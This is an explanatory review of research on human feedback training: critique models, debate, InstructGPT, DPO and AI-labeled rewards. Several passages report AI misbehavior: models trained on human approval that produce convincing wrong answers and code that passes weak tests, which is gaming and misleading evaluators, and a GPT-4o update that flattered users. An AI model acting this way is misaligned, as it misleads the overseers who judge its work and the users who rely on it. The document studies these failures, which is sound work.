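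Training on the flaw score without the critiques could repeat people's mistakes, because the model learned the score from their labels. People will miss more flaws on harder tasks. A critique can help even when the labels are wrong. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a common security vulnerability in computer code that nobody has discovered. No label would mention it, but a programmer might be able to confirm it if a model pointed it out.

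The model may not really "know" about these errors. The researchers suggested that it might recognize a labeler's writing style and guess how careful that labeler usually is. Some judgments are also hard to put into words, just as people can tell a cat from a dog without being able to say how. The researchers also measured quality by the opinions of labelers, who often miss flaws.

The team also looked for the gap on four artificial tasks with known answers. The gap appeared on logic puzzles, but critiques did better than the flaw score on addition and reading comprehension. In these tests a program checked whether each critique was correct, and those checks supplied some information about the truth that the flaw score didn't use.

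Another test compared each honest summary with its misleading partner. The flaw score identified the honest one more accurately than the helpfulness score of the model's best critique, however many critiques the model wrote. The helpfulness score may be as high for a correct remark about spelling as for a correct report of an invented fact. If so, a rule that rejects any summary with a valid critique would often reject good ones.

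### Critique or division

With critiques, a labeler judges a whole summary but checks only specific claims about it, whereas a labeler in the book project judged one small piece of work in full. For example, a critic that had read *Dear Edward* could have corrected the summary's mistake about who gave Edward the money by pointing to the right page. A labeler who saw only other summaries could not have done this.

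Critique works only if the critic finds the flaw. If it reports nothing, the labeler can't tell whether the summary is good or the critic is weak. Dividing a book into passages ensures that each one gets read, but nobody looks for a pattern that runs through all of them. A critic given the whole novel could point out that a summary leaves out the resentment between two sisters and cite five examples. The labeler would still have to decide whether five examples make a major theme, which is difficult without reading the book. Complaints about omissions were the most common kind in 2022, and are harder to settle than complaints about facts.

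Using critiques to supervise hard tasks makes sense only if critiques are easier to judge than answers. In the 2022 data, labelers agreed with one another about 75% of the time when ranking critiques, no more often than when ranking answers. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that a misleading critique of a good summary may look just like a good critique of a poor one. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) has people judge critiques of critiques instead. It attributes the success of its human experiments partly to letting participants choose between two views instead of judging one on its own.

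Splitting a question into subtasks can also leave out what the question was meant to find out. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini split questions into about nine subtasks each and pass the subtasks it was unsure of to people. This raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts but didn't help people detect deception by an AI system. For a conversation about gardening, the model wrote subtasks about gardening and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell by 42 points, but the test included at most about 15 of those questions.

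### Critics for code

OpenAI next applied the idea to code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 and trained with a reward model and PPO. This time, contractors created training data by inserting subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, describing them, and rating critiques of the altered code. They were asked to insert bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse, probably because contractors disagreed more often when they had no known bug to look for.

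CriticGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with ChatGPT's own errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But the models also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones, so the team added a step that scores many critiques and gives each a bonus for every problem it lists. A larger bonus leads to fewer missed bugs but more false alarms, and the team didn't know which balance would be best for training.

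Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique were more thorough than contractors working alone, but not more thorough than the model alone. They reported fewer false bugs than the model did.

The team also used CriticGPT to recheck ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. Reviewers who saw the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases, compared with 6% when a second contractor rated the answers without a critique. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% appears to cover only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, while the 6% covers flawless-rated answers in general. CriticGPT may therefore have been good both at choosing which answers to recheck and at helping people see what was wrong with them.

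Like the 2022 team, McAleese and colleagues didn't train an assistant on judgments made with the critic's help, because the experiment was too expensive. They warned that critics might introduce consistent new biases into the labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found a similar effect among 410 crowdworkers who labeled texts with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions didn't make the workers faster, but they did make them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. When the researchers used these labels to grade the model, its F1 score on some categories rose by as much as 0.56.

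### Does help make people more accurate?

People often accept wrong help along with right help. Xu and colleagues also showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the model was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, while the model alone scored 37.7%. Human accuracy improved by 17 points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5 points where it was wrong.

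In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested nine ways of helping people with a fact-checking task. They focused on 280 sentences where their AI fact-checker was unsure and less accurate than people. People working without help were right 69.3% of the time. Showing them the AI's reasoning and verdict helped when the verdict was correct and hurt when it was wrong, so there was no clear overall gain. Only showing search results and quotations without a verdict helped significantly, raising accuracy to 73.3%. A critique is closer to the AI's reasoning and verdict, because it also states a conclusion.

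Using the AI's verdict where it was confident and people's verdicts elsewhere gave 89.3% accuracy over all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Accuracy reached 91.3% when people saw the quotations, but they worked later than the unassisted group, and some had already practiced the task. In a final round, combining verdicts in the same way with practiced people gave 90.3%, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. People were now less accurate when shown the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence than when they worked alone.

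In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people difficult questions that GPT-4 answers correctly 75% of the time and told them the model was usually but not always right. Reading arguments for both answers before talking to the model gave no overall advantage, though it helped when the model was wrong. In a second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were false.

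They also reexamined a more encouraging 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Some of that gain may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and trusting the model when they didn't. This strategy stops helping once the model knows everything people know.

Debate gives the judge critiques of both answers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser. The accuracy of people with mainstream views fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when that adviser argued against what they already believed.

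Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on little-known scientific and technical subjects. Judges chose between two statements, and by design about half of them began with a false belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a single adviser argued for an assigned answer. Guessing would give 50%, and the percentages are consistent with groups of only 92 and 80 people, respectively. The debate group improved significantly on its own starting point, but its final lead over the other group could be due to chance.

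Debate was less reliable when language models were the judges. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

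## From summaries to general assistants

Dividing books and training critics were attempts to supervise work that people can't easily judge, while other members of the summarization team applied the basic method to everyday requests. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalled that the 2020 paper had polished the 2019 result until it seemed ready for production, and that his colleague Ryan Lowe ended up leading the effort to put it to use. That effort produced InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT.

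GPT-3 had learned only to continue text. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story assignments. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-3 to do what the user asked, and the resulting model wrote the story. They chose this prompt to illustrate the difference, but they did not select the answers from several attempts.

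### What carried over

Ouyang's group said it used the method of the 2019 and 2020 papers. It first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that labelers wrote. It then trained a reward model on labelers' comparisons of answers, using the same pairwise loss. Finally, it used PPO to train the imitation model to score highly on the reward model, with a KL penalty for moving too far from its original outputs.

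Many details were also the same. The value network started as a copy of the reward model. The researchers shifted the reward scores so that the labelers' example answers averaged zero, as Stiennon's group had done with the reference summaries. Each episode still consisted of one prompt and one answer, so the model got no reward for how a longer conversation turned out.

| Part of the method | Reddit summaries, 2020 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
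|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Reddit posts | Requests from OpenAI's customers, plus some written by labelers |
| Examples to imitate | Summaries by Reddit users | Answers by contractors, for about 13,000 prompts |
| Human judgments | 64,832 choices between two summaries | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers, for about 33,000 prompts |
| Largest policy | 6.7 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
| Reward model | Same size as the policy | 6 billion parameters for every policy |
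| Policy training | PPO with a KL penalty | The same, plus practice on GPT-3's original training text |
| Labelers | About 80 | About 40, after a screening test |

The close supervision of labelers also carried over, including the training, detailed instructions and shared chat room. The screening test measured how well applicants recognized and handled sensitive material and how often they agreed with the researchers. The contractors then agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, about as often as the researchers had agreed with each other in 2020 (73%), although the tasks were far more varied.

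### What changed

The biggest change was in the prompts. Most came from customers trying an earlier InstructGPT, trained only on demonstrations, on a test page called the Playground. A notice there told them that OpenAI might train on what they typed. Labelers wrote the first prompts because people rarely gave GPT-3 plain instructions. The team used at most 200 prompts per user and tested the models on prompts from users who had contributed nothing to training.

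Only 4.2% of the customers' prompts were for summarization. In almost half, customers asked the model to write something new, such as a story. Labelers comparing Reddit summaries could check them against the post, but those comparing answers to customers' prompts often had to guess what the customer wanted. The researchers told them to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear.

OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers also had to decide how to prioritize good qualities that conflict, for example when a user asks for something harmful. Labelers put helpfulness to the user first during training, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because the researchers said these were what they really cared about.

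The rankings made better use of labelers' time. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons from one reading of the prompt, so 33,000 prompts must have yielded between 200,000 and 1.2 million. But these comparisons overlap, since a person who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. Nine answers can be put in 362,880 orders, so a full ranking contains at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 independent choices could contain.

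At first, the team shuffled all the comparisons together. Each answer appeared in several of them, so the reward model overfitted (learned the training examples too closely to generalize) in a single pass through the data. Processing all the comparisons from one prompt together solved this. It also reduced computation, because the reward model had to score each answer only once.

The other addition addressed a loss of abilities. After PPO, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang's group called this an "alignment tax" and worried that a high tax would tempt developers to use unaligned models. A stronger KL penalty didn't fully solve the problem and substantially reduced the reward. This is understandable, since the penalty compares the two models only on the policy's answers to customers' prompts, and few of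 those ask for a translation.

The team instead had the policy keep practicing on ordinary text while it trained on feedback. The full objective was to maximize

average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x))] + γ · average of log π(z)

The first part is the reward with its KL penalty, as in 2020. In the second part, z is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data, and γ sets the weight of this part. The policy therefore loses reward if it assigns lower probability to ordinary text. This change reversed most of the drops in performance and hardly affected labelers' preferences, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two tests of reading comprehension.

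### A small model preferred to a large one

Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. Training the largest InstructGPT with PPO took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3, and the researchers concluded that aligning existing models was, for the time being, a better investment than building larger ones.

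The larger model was a hundred times the size of the smaller one, compared with ten times in 2020, but it was a weaker baseline. The larger model in 2020 had learned to summarize by imitation, whereas GPT-3 had no training in following instructions. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a text that, placed before the prompts, would make GPT-3 behave more like an assistant. With the better text, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 still lost to the small model, and its loss rate against the InstructGPT of its own size fell from 85% to 71%.

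The test prompts also favored InstructGPT, since customers had written them for an earlier version of it. The team repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results changed little. Labelers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had. But both groups came from the same companies and were judging other people's requests.

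The answers people prefer are also not always correct. On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, such as summarization, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. According to the paper's introduction, InstructGPT gives truthful and informative answers on this test about twice as often as GPT-3, while the results section calls the improvement "small but significant". When researchers explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

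The researchers acknowledged that the model had learned the preferences of about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The contractors followed OpenAI's instructions in judging answers to prompts from OpenAI's customers. OpenAI had admitted those customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. Usually only one contractor ranked the answers to a prompt, so the team often couldn't tell where people would have disagreed.

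### Approval and correctness

In 2019, the summarization model learned to copy because labelers rewarded copying. InstructGPT had a milder version of this problem. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspected that it hedged because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows.

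Researchers could easily spot the copying and the hedging. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training on human approval can also teach a model to make errors that people miss. They chose two tasks with known answers. In one, the model answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

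They trained models with 7 billion parameters, first by imitation and then by PPO. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they watched how people check programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests each, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward agreed with human judgments nearly as well as people agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

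They then hired 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 students who knew Python. The evaluators had three minutes per question or ten per program, earned more for correct judgments, and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF. Each arrow in the table runs from before RLHF to after it.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, in points | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers that people approved |
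|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers, but the answers were hardly more often correct. Guessing between the two options would have made them wrong half the time, and in the first row they did worse than that. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it, so they weren't being lazy.

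The trained models made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One program shown in the paper passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program the model wrote before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clearer structure made the mistake easy to find. As a check, the researchers also rewarded models for actual correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers fooled people far less often.

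### Was this ordinary RLHF?

Wen's group claimed to have shown that standard training produces misleading answers even when no one designs the reward to do so. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this after reviewing the code. They had planned to build on the work and noticed that the models they trained gave the same option about 98% of the time.

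They found that in the question task the program cut each story off after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. By GPT-4o's estimate, this left too little text to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model received none of the story. The policy therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't score answers for correctness, so training could only make the arguments more persuasive.

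Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward, using a newer model (Llama 3.1) and giving both the trained model and the reward model the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during PPO, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories and hid them from the reward model again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. The newer model must therefore have mattered too, which undercuts their statement that the missing text accounts entirely for the original effect. The difference may be slight, though, because a model that starts at 49% on two-option questions has little accuracy to lose.

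The critics reran only one of the three settings and none of the human evaluations. They think the programming result is less affected. However, the code truncated about a third of the programming prompts and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the version of their critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen's team. The team said that widely used training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that it hid the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate judges who have no time to check long sources. The original paper mentions neither choice and presents its setup as standard practice. The question results are therefore better evidence about what happens when the judge can't check the answer than about how often this happens in normal training. In the book project,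 by contrast, the labelers saw everything that went into a summary.

### The flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives the example of a user who said they felt like both a god and a prophet. The model replied, "That's incredibly powerful." OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, the problem was clear by Sunday, and the company began withdrawing the update on Monday.

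OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It also says that users sometimes favor agreeable answers, which probably made the shift larger. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse.

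*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions under which preference data tilts the reward and the tilt then changes the model's behavior. As an invented example of how several individually harmless changes could add up to such a tilt, suppose the reward for a candid answer is 0.5 points higher than for a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance toward flattery by 0.2. One change leaves the candid answer 0.3 points ahead, but all three together put the flattering answer 0.1 ahead. If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer, and training optimized perfectly with β at 0.05, the candid answer would be about 400 times as likely as the flattering one after one change, but the flattering answer would be about 7 times as likely after all three.

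OpenAI's account is an early assessment and contains no measurements, so it's impossible to say how much of the flattery came from the feedback buttons. But the company's tests were poorly suited to finding it. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those that could block a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the new model with a small group of users, who seemed to like it, judging by measures such as thumbs-up clicks and side-by-side preferences. A model rewarded for what users approve of can be expected to do well on that test, the same circularity that Ziegler's team had called perilous in 2019. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' reactions were positive.

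The users who clicked the buttons were also very different from the labelers of 2020. They had no training or instructions, and they were rating answers to their own questions, often about their own lives. Chandna and colleagues make a similar distinction. They accept that training on user feedback has produced manipulative behavior in real products, but doubt that Wen's group showed the same for paid labelers. Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ouyang's group had noted a similar risk in 2022, that a customer might want a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want.

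### Did the research help safety?

Christiano posted his defense of RLHF research in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. Before 2017, he wrote, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so they weren't interested in what might go wrong once it worked. He wanted to get the basic method working so he could study its failures and build amplification and debate on it.

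The main objection is that RLHF made language models easier to sell and so sped up AI development in general. Under Christiano's post, one commenter argued that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He put its effect at the equivalent of $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He also argued that between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other lab focused on capabilities built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had largely founded.

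Christiano replied that ChatGPT owed its success mostly to its design as a conversational assistant, its ease of use, and the public's ignorance of how good language models had become. He thought a model trained by imitation on good dialogues would have had much the same effect, and that someone would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially.

The disagreement over the sums was smaller than it first seemed. The commenter was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, including the big technology companies' own spending, and Christiano agreed that ChatGPT might have added 2% to 5% to that. He guessed that without ChatGPT's release, artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) would arrive one to four weeks later. The commenter guessed 8 to 16 weeks, mainly because he expected the extra money to go more directly into such systems.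 All these figures are guesses, and they concern ChatGPT as a whole. The effect of RLHF research would be some fraction of ChatGPT's effect, and the effect of doing that research early would be smaller still.

The size of that fraction depends on how much RLHF adds to imitation. InstructGPT provides some evidence. Labelers preferred its 175-billion-parameter model to one of the same size trained only on demonstrations 73% of the time. On the scale inside σ, that is a lead of about 1.0, out of a total lead over GPT-3 of about 1.7. So the reward model and PPO account for more than half of the gain in labelers' preferences, which doesn't fit well with Christiano's remark that imitation "works nearly as well". But he was talking about business value, and a product can succeed even if people sometimes prefer another model's answers.

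Commenters also compared two later OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Christiano thought the difference was modest, while another commenter found ChatGPT far better at dialogue than text-davinci-002. But text-davinci-002 had also learned from human judgments, because OpenAI trained it to imitate the model outputs that reviewers had rated highest. The comparison therefore shows at most what PPO adds to a simpler use of human ratings, much as the comparison with best-of-N did in the 2020 experiments.

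Later in the thread, the critic called Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing, economically unviable. He relied on another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

Some people object that RLHF hides problems by teaching models to avoid behavior that looks bad. Christiano accepted that some bad behavior looks fine, but answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or deliberately use a weak judge and check the results with a stronger one. Wen's group did something similar a year later. Others think training on human evaluations can never be enough for very capable systems. He replied that most of their arguments apply only to AI beyond human level, and nobody knows how far beyond.

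Christiano gave more weight to his own objection that most of the work meant to build on RLHF didn't function well with GPT-3, so safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF. He had expected debate and task decomposition to start giving interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Starting early therefore helped less than he had hoped, though it did produce the methods and experience that OpenAI used for the books and the critics. Nobody has measured this benefit or the few weeks' acceleration, so the two are hard to compare.

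### Human comparisons among other rewards

By 2025, OpenAI described training its models with reward signals from many sources, rather than with a single reward model fitted to people's comparisons. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that it first trains a model to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models, then applies reinforcement learning. The reward signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's published rules for its models, and liked by users. OpenAI did not say which signals come from people's comparisons, another model's judgments or a program, or which signal was the main one.

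Human comparisons are most useful for qualities such as tone and helpfulness, which no program can check. The 2025 textbook says that RLHF now focuses in practice on matching human preferences for "style and performance", and that industrial training after the first stage has many goals besides alignment. For code and mathematics, a program can often check the result, so people needn't judge each answer. But the check has to be thorough. In Wen's experiment, a program could verify whether code passed the two easiest tests, and rewarding a model for passing them produced code that fooled people.

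A model can also judge answers in place of the labelers. Christiano wrote in the 2023 thread that his team had discussed this early on, expecting that models might one day predict human preferences well enough that nobody would need to collect new comparisons. Such a model can judge far more answers than people can, but if it predicts their preferences accurately, it will also favor agreeable answers, as people do.

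After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give more weight to testers who spend time talking to a model before its release, and to hold the model back because of their concerns even when users' ratings look good. It also promised to treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week.

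## The Reddit data as a test for later methods

OpenAI put its human comparisons of Reddit summaries online, and researchers elsewhere have used them ever since to test new training methods. Stiennon's group reported 64,832 comparisons, but the public files contain many more. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), which studies how well standard statistical models describe people's choices, counts 92,842 for training and 84,625 for validation after a few exclusions. The training files are probably larger than the reported set because they include a later batch. The summaries come from 81 sources, including people and models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters.

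The short texts also keep training runs short and make bad summaries easier to spot than mistakes in an assistant's answer, which might be 800 lines of code. The 2020 paper reported how its models improved with size, so anyone who rebuilt the system could check whether it worked by comparing results.

### Reproducing the 2020 results

Shengyi Huang of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, and colleagues rebuilt the system in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024). They trained models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, four times each from different random starting points. They used a single learning rate throughout, whereas the original team had searched for good rates at each stage.

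As in 2020, larger models did better. They had higher ROUGE scores after imitation, more accurate reward models, and policies that beat the human references more often. The two larger sizes also outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter policy that OpenAI had released. GPT-3.5, rather than people, judged the summaries, and it preferred those of the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy to the references nearly 80% of the time. The policies wrote longer summaries than the supervised baselines, but they also won at equal lengths.

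The paper lists 25 details that others would need to get right, and several concern how a summary ends. A language model finishes a text by writing a special end token. Training software pads short texts to a common length, often with that same token, and leaves the padding out of the loss. The real end token is then left out too, so the model doesn't learn to write it and tends to keep writing past the point where the summary should end. Huang's team avoided this by padding with a different token.

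The reward also depends on the end token, because training adjusts the reward model's score only at that position. In one printed example, the scores at earlier positions fall as low as −7.04, while the end token gets 0.65. A summary that reaches the length limit without an end token has no valid score, so the team gave it a fixed −1. The team also switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. PPO and the KL penalty both compare the probabilities that models give to the same summary, and dropout would change them at random.

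Huang and colleagues give reasons for most of these choices but few measurements, so it is hard to say which ones led to success. They tested reward whitening, which rescales each batch of rewards to a common spread. Whitening led to shorter summaries that were preferred less often, but it made little difference to preference when summaries were the same length.

Two of the four smallest policies failed. They ended about 50 and 85 nats from their baselines, while the final 2020 policies, trained with the same β of 0.05, ended 14 and 18 nats from theirs. Even after the KL penalty, the two failed policies had higher total reward than the other runs, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. They had learned to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

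The reward models agreed with the labelers on 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% of the validation comparisons, from the smallest model to the largest. These comparisons are harder than the training ones because they involve 241 pairings of summary sources, compared with 47 in training. The researchers were surprised that accuracy was high both when labelers marked their confidence as 9 and when they marked it as 1. The figures below are for the largest reward model.

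| Labeler's mark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model agreed | 79.5% | 71.8% | 67.4% | 58.9% | 58.1% | 65.5% | 70.4% | 76.5% |

The scale recorded the labelers' choice as well as their confidence, so 1 means certainty that one summary is better and 9 means certainty that the other is. Huang's team misread 1 as very low confidence. When the scale is read correctly, the reward model does best on the comparisons that people found easy, as one would expect, and is not far above chance on close calls.

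### Training without a separate reward model

To avoid the cost of PPO, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train the policy on the comparisons themselves. Their method, DPO, starts from the same penalized reward as the 2020 work. Written as an exact probability, the ideal policy for that reward is

π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where ρ is the starting model and Z(x) is a number that makes the probabilities of all possible summaries add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible summary. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

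r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Two summaries of the same post have the same β log Z(x), so it cancels in the pairwise loss. If a is the summary that the labeler preferred and b is the other one, the loss becomes

loss = −log σ(β log[π(a|x)/ρ(a|x)] − β log[π(b|x)/ρ(b|x)])

The formula uses only the probabilities that two language models assign to existing texts, so training needs no reward model, value network or new summaries.

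For summaries, Rafailov's team set β to 0.5. Suppose training has made the preferred summary four times as likely as under the starting model, and the rejected summary half as likely. The difference inside σ is 0.5 × log 8, about 1.04, so the predicted probability of the labeler's choice is 74% and the loss is 0.30. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69.

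Each comparison raises the preferred summary's probability and lowers the other's. The update is weighted in proportion to the chance the policy still gives to the wrong choice, here 26%. A simpler method without this weighting made the model fill its summaries with the word "when".

The team tested DPO by training GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on the 2020 comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge. DPO's summaries beat the human references about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, each at its best setting for the randomness of the output. PPO's win rate fell much more than DPO's when the output was more random. DPO also beat the best result from best-of-N. Training the model only to imitate the summaries that labelers preferred did not significantly improve on the supervised baseline, so the gain came from also using the rejected summaries.

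The researchers also asked 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students, to compare DPO's summaries with PPO's, and the volunteers chose DPO's in 58% of 272 judgments. Most pairs had two judges, so the judgments aren't independent, and the lead is a little over two standard errors. Neither method did well on news articles, where GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26% of the time.

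How much this shows about DPO depends on how good the PPO baseline was. Huang's team later used PPO to train a model of similar size on the same comparisons, and it beat the references nearly 80% of the time. The judges and their instructions were different, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is several times DPO's four-point lead. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) suggests that PPO leaves room for improvement even when it works. It rebuilt Huang's smallest setup and calculated the highest reward that a policy could reach at each distance from the starting model. Best-of-N came close to that limit, but PPO and GRPO, a newer reinforcement learning method, fell short of it.

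DPO's derivation also assumes that the policy reaches the optimum, but real training stops short of it. Huang and colleagues used DPO policies as reward models, scoring summaries with the formula above. At all three sizes and from all four starting points, the DPO policies predicted the labelers' choices less accurately than ordinary reward models did. One suspected reason is that an ordinary reward model can change its score by adjusting its last layer, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many words.

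### A language model in place of the labelers

DPO removed the reward model but still needed human comparisons. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) tested reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which keeps the reward model but trains it on labels from a language model instead of people. The test was clean because they trained two reward models on the same pairs of summaries from the 2020 data, one with OpenAI's human labels and the other with labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model.

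PaLM 2 received the post and both summaries, generated an explanation of which was better and why, and then output "1" or "2". The researchers used the probabilities of the two answers as the label, so a close call could be labeled 60 to 40. They repeated this with the summaries in the opposite order and averaged the results, because the model's choice sometimes depended on the order. The largest version picked the same position both times in 18% of cases, and the smallest did so in 56%.

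The summarizer was the smallest PaLM 2 model. Human raters ranked summaries from the supervised baseline and the two trained policies.

| Comparison | Win rate | Win rate at equal length |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against supervised baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Human labels against supervised baseline | 73% | 61% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% |
| Labels from the smallest model against supervised baseline | 68% | 59% |

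On this task, AI labels were about as useful as human labels, and combining the two didn't help. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much. But length explains more than half of the lead over the baseline, measured in log-odds, for both the policy trained on AI labels and the one trained on human labels, compared with about a third in 2020.

The paper also reports that PaLM 2's choices matched the human labels 78% of the time, and compares this with the 73% to 77% agreement among people in 2020. The comparison favors the model because the 78% covers only comparisons marked 1, 2, 8 or 9, where the labelers were confident. Huang's largest reward model agreed with the labelers on 70% to 80% of such comparisons, but on 69% of all comparisons.

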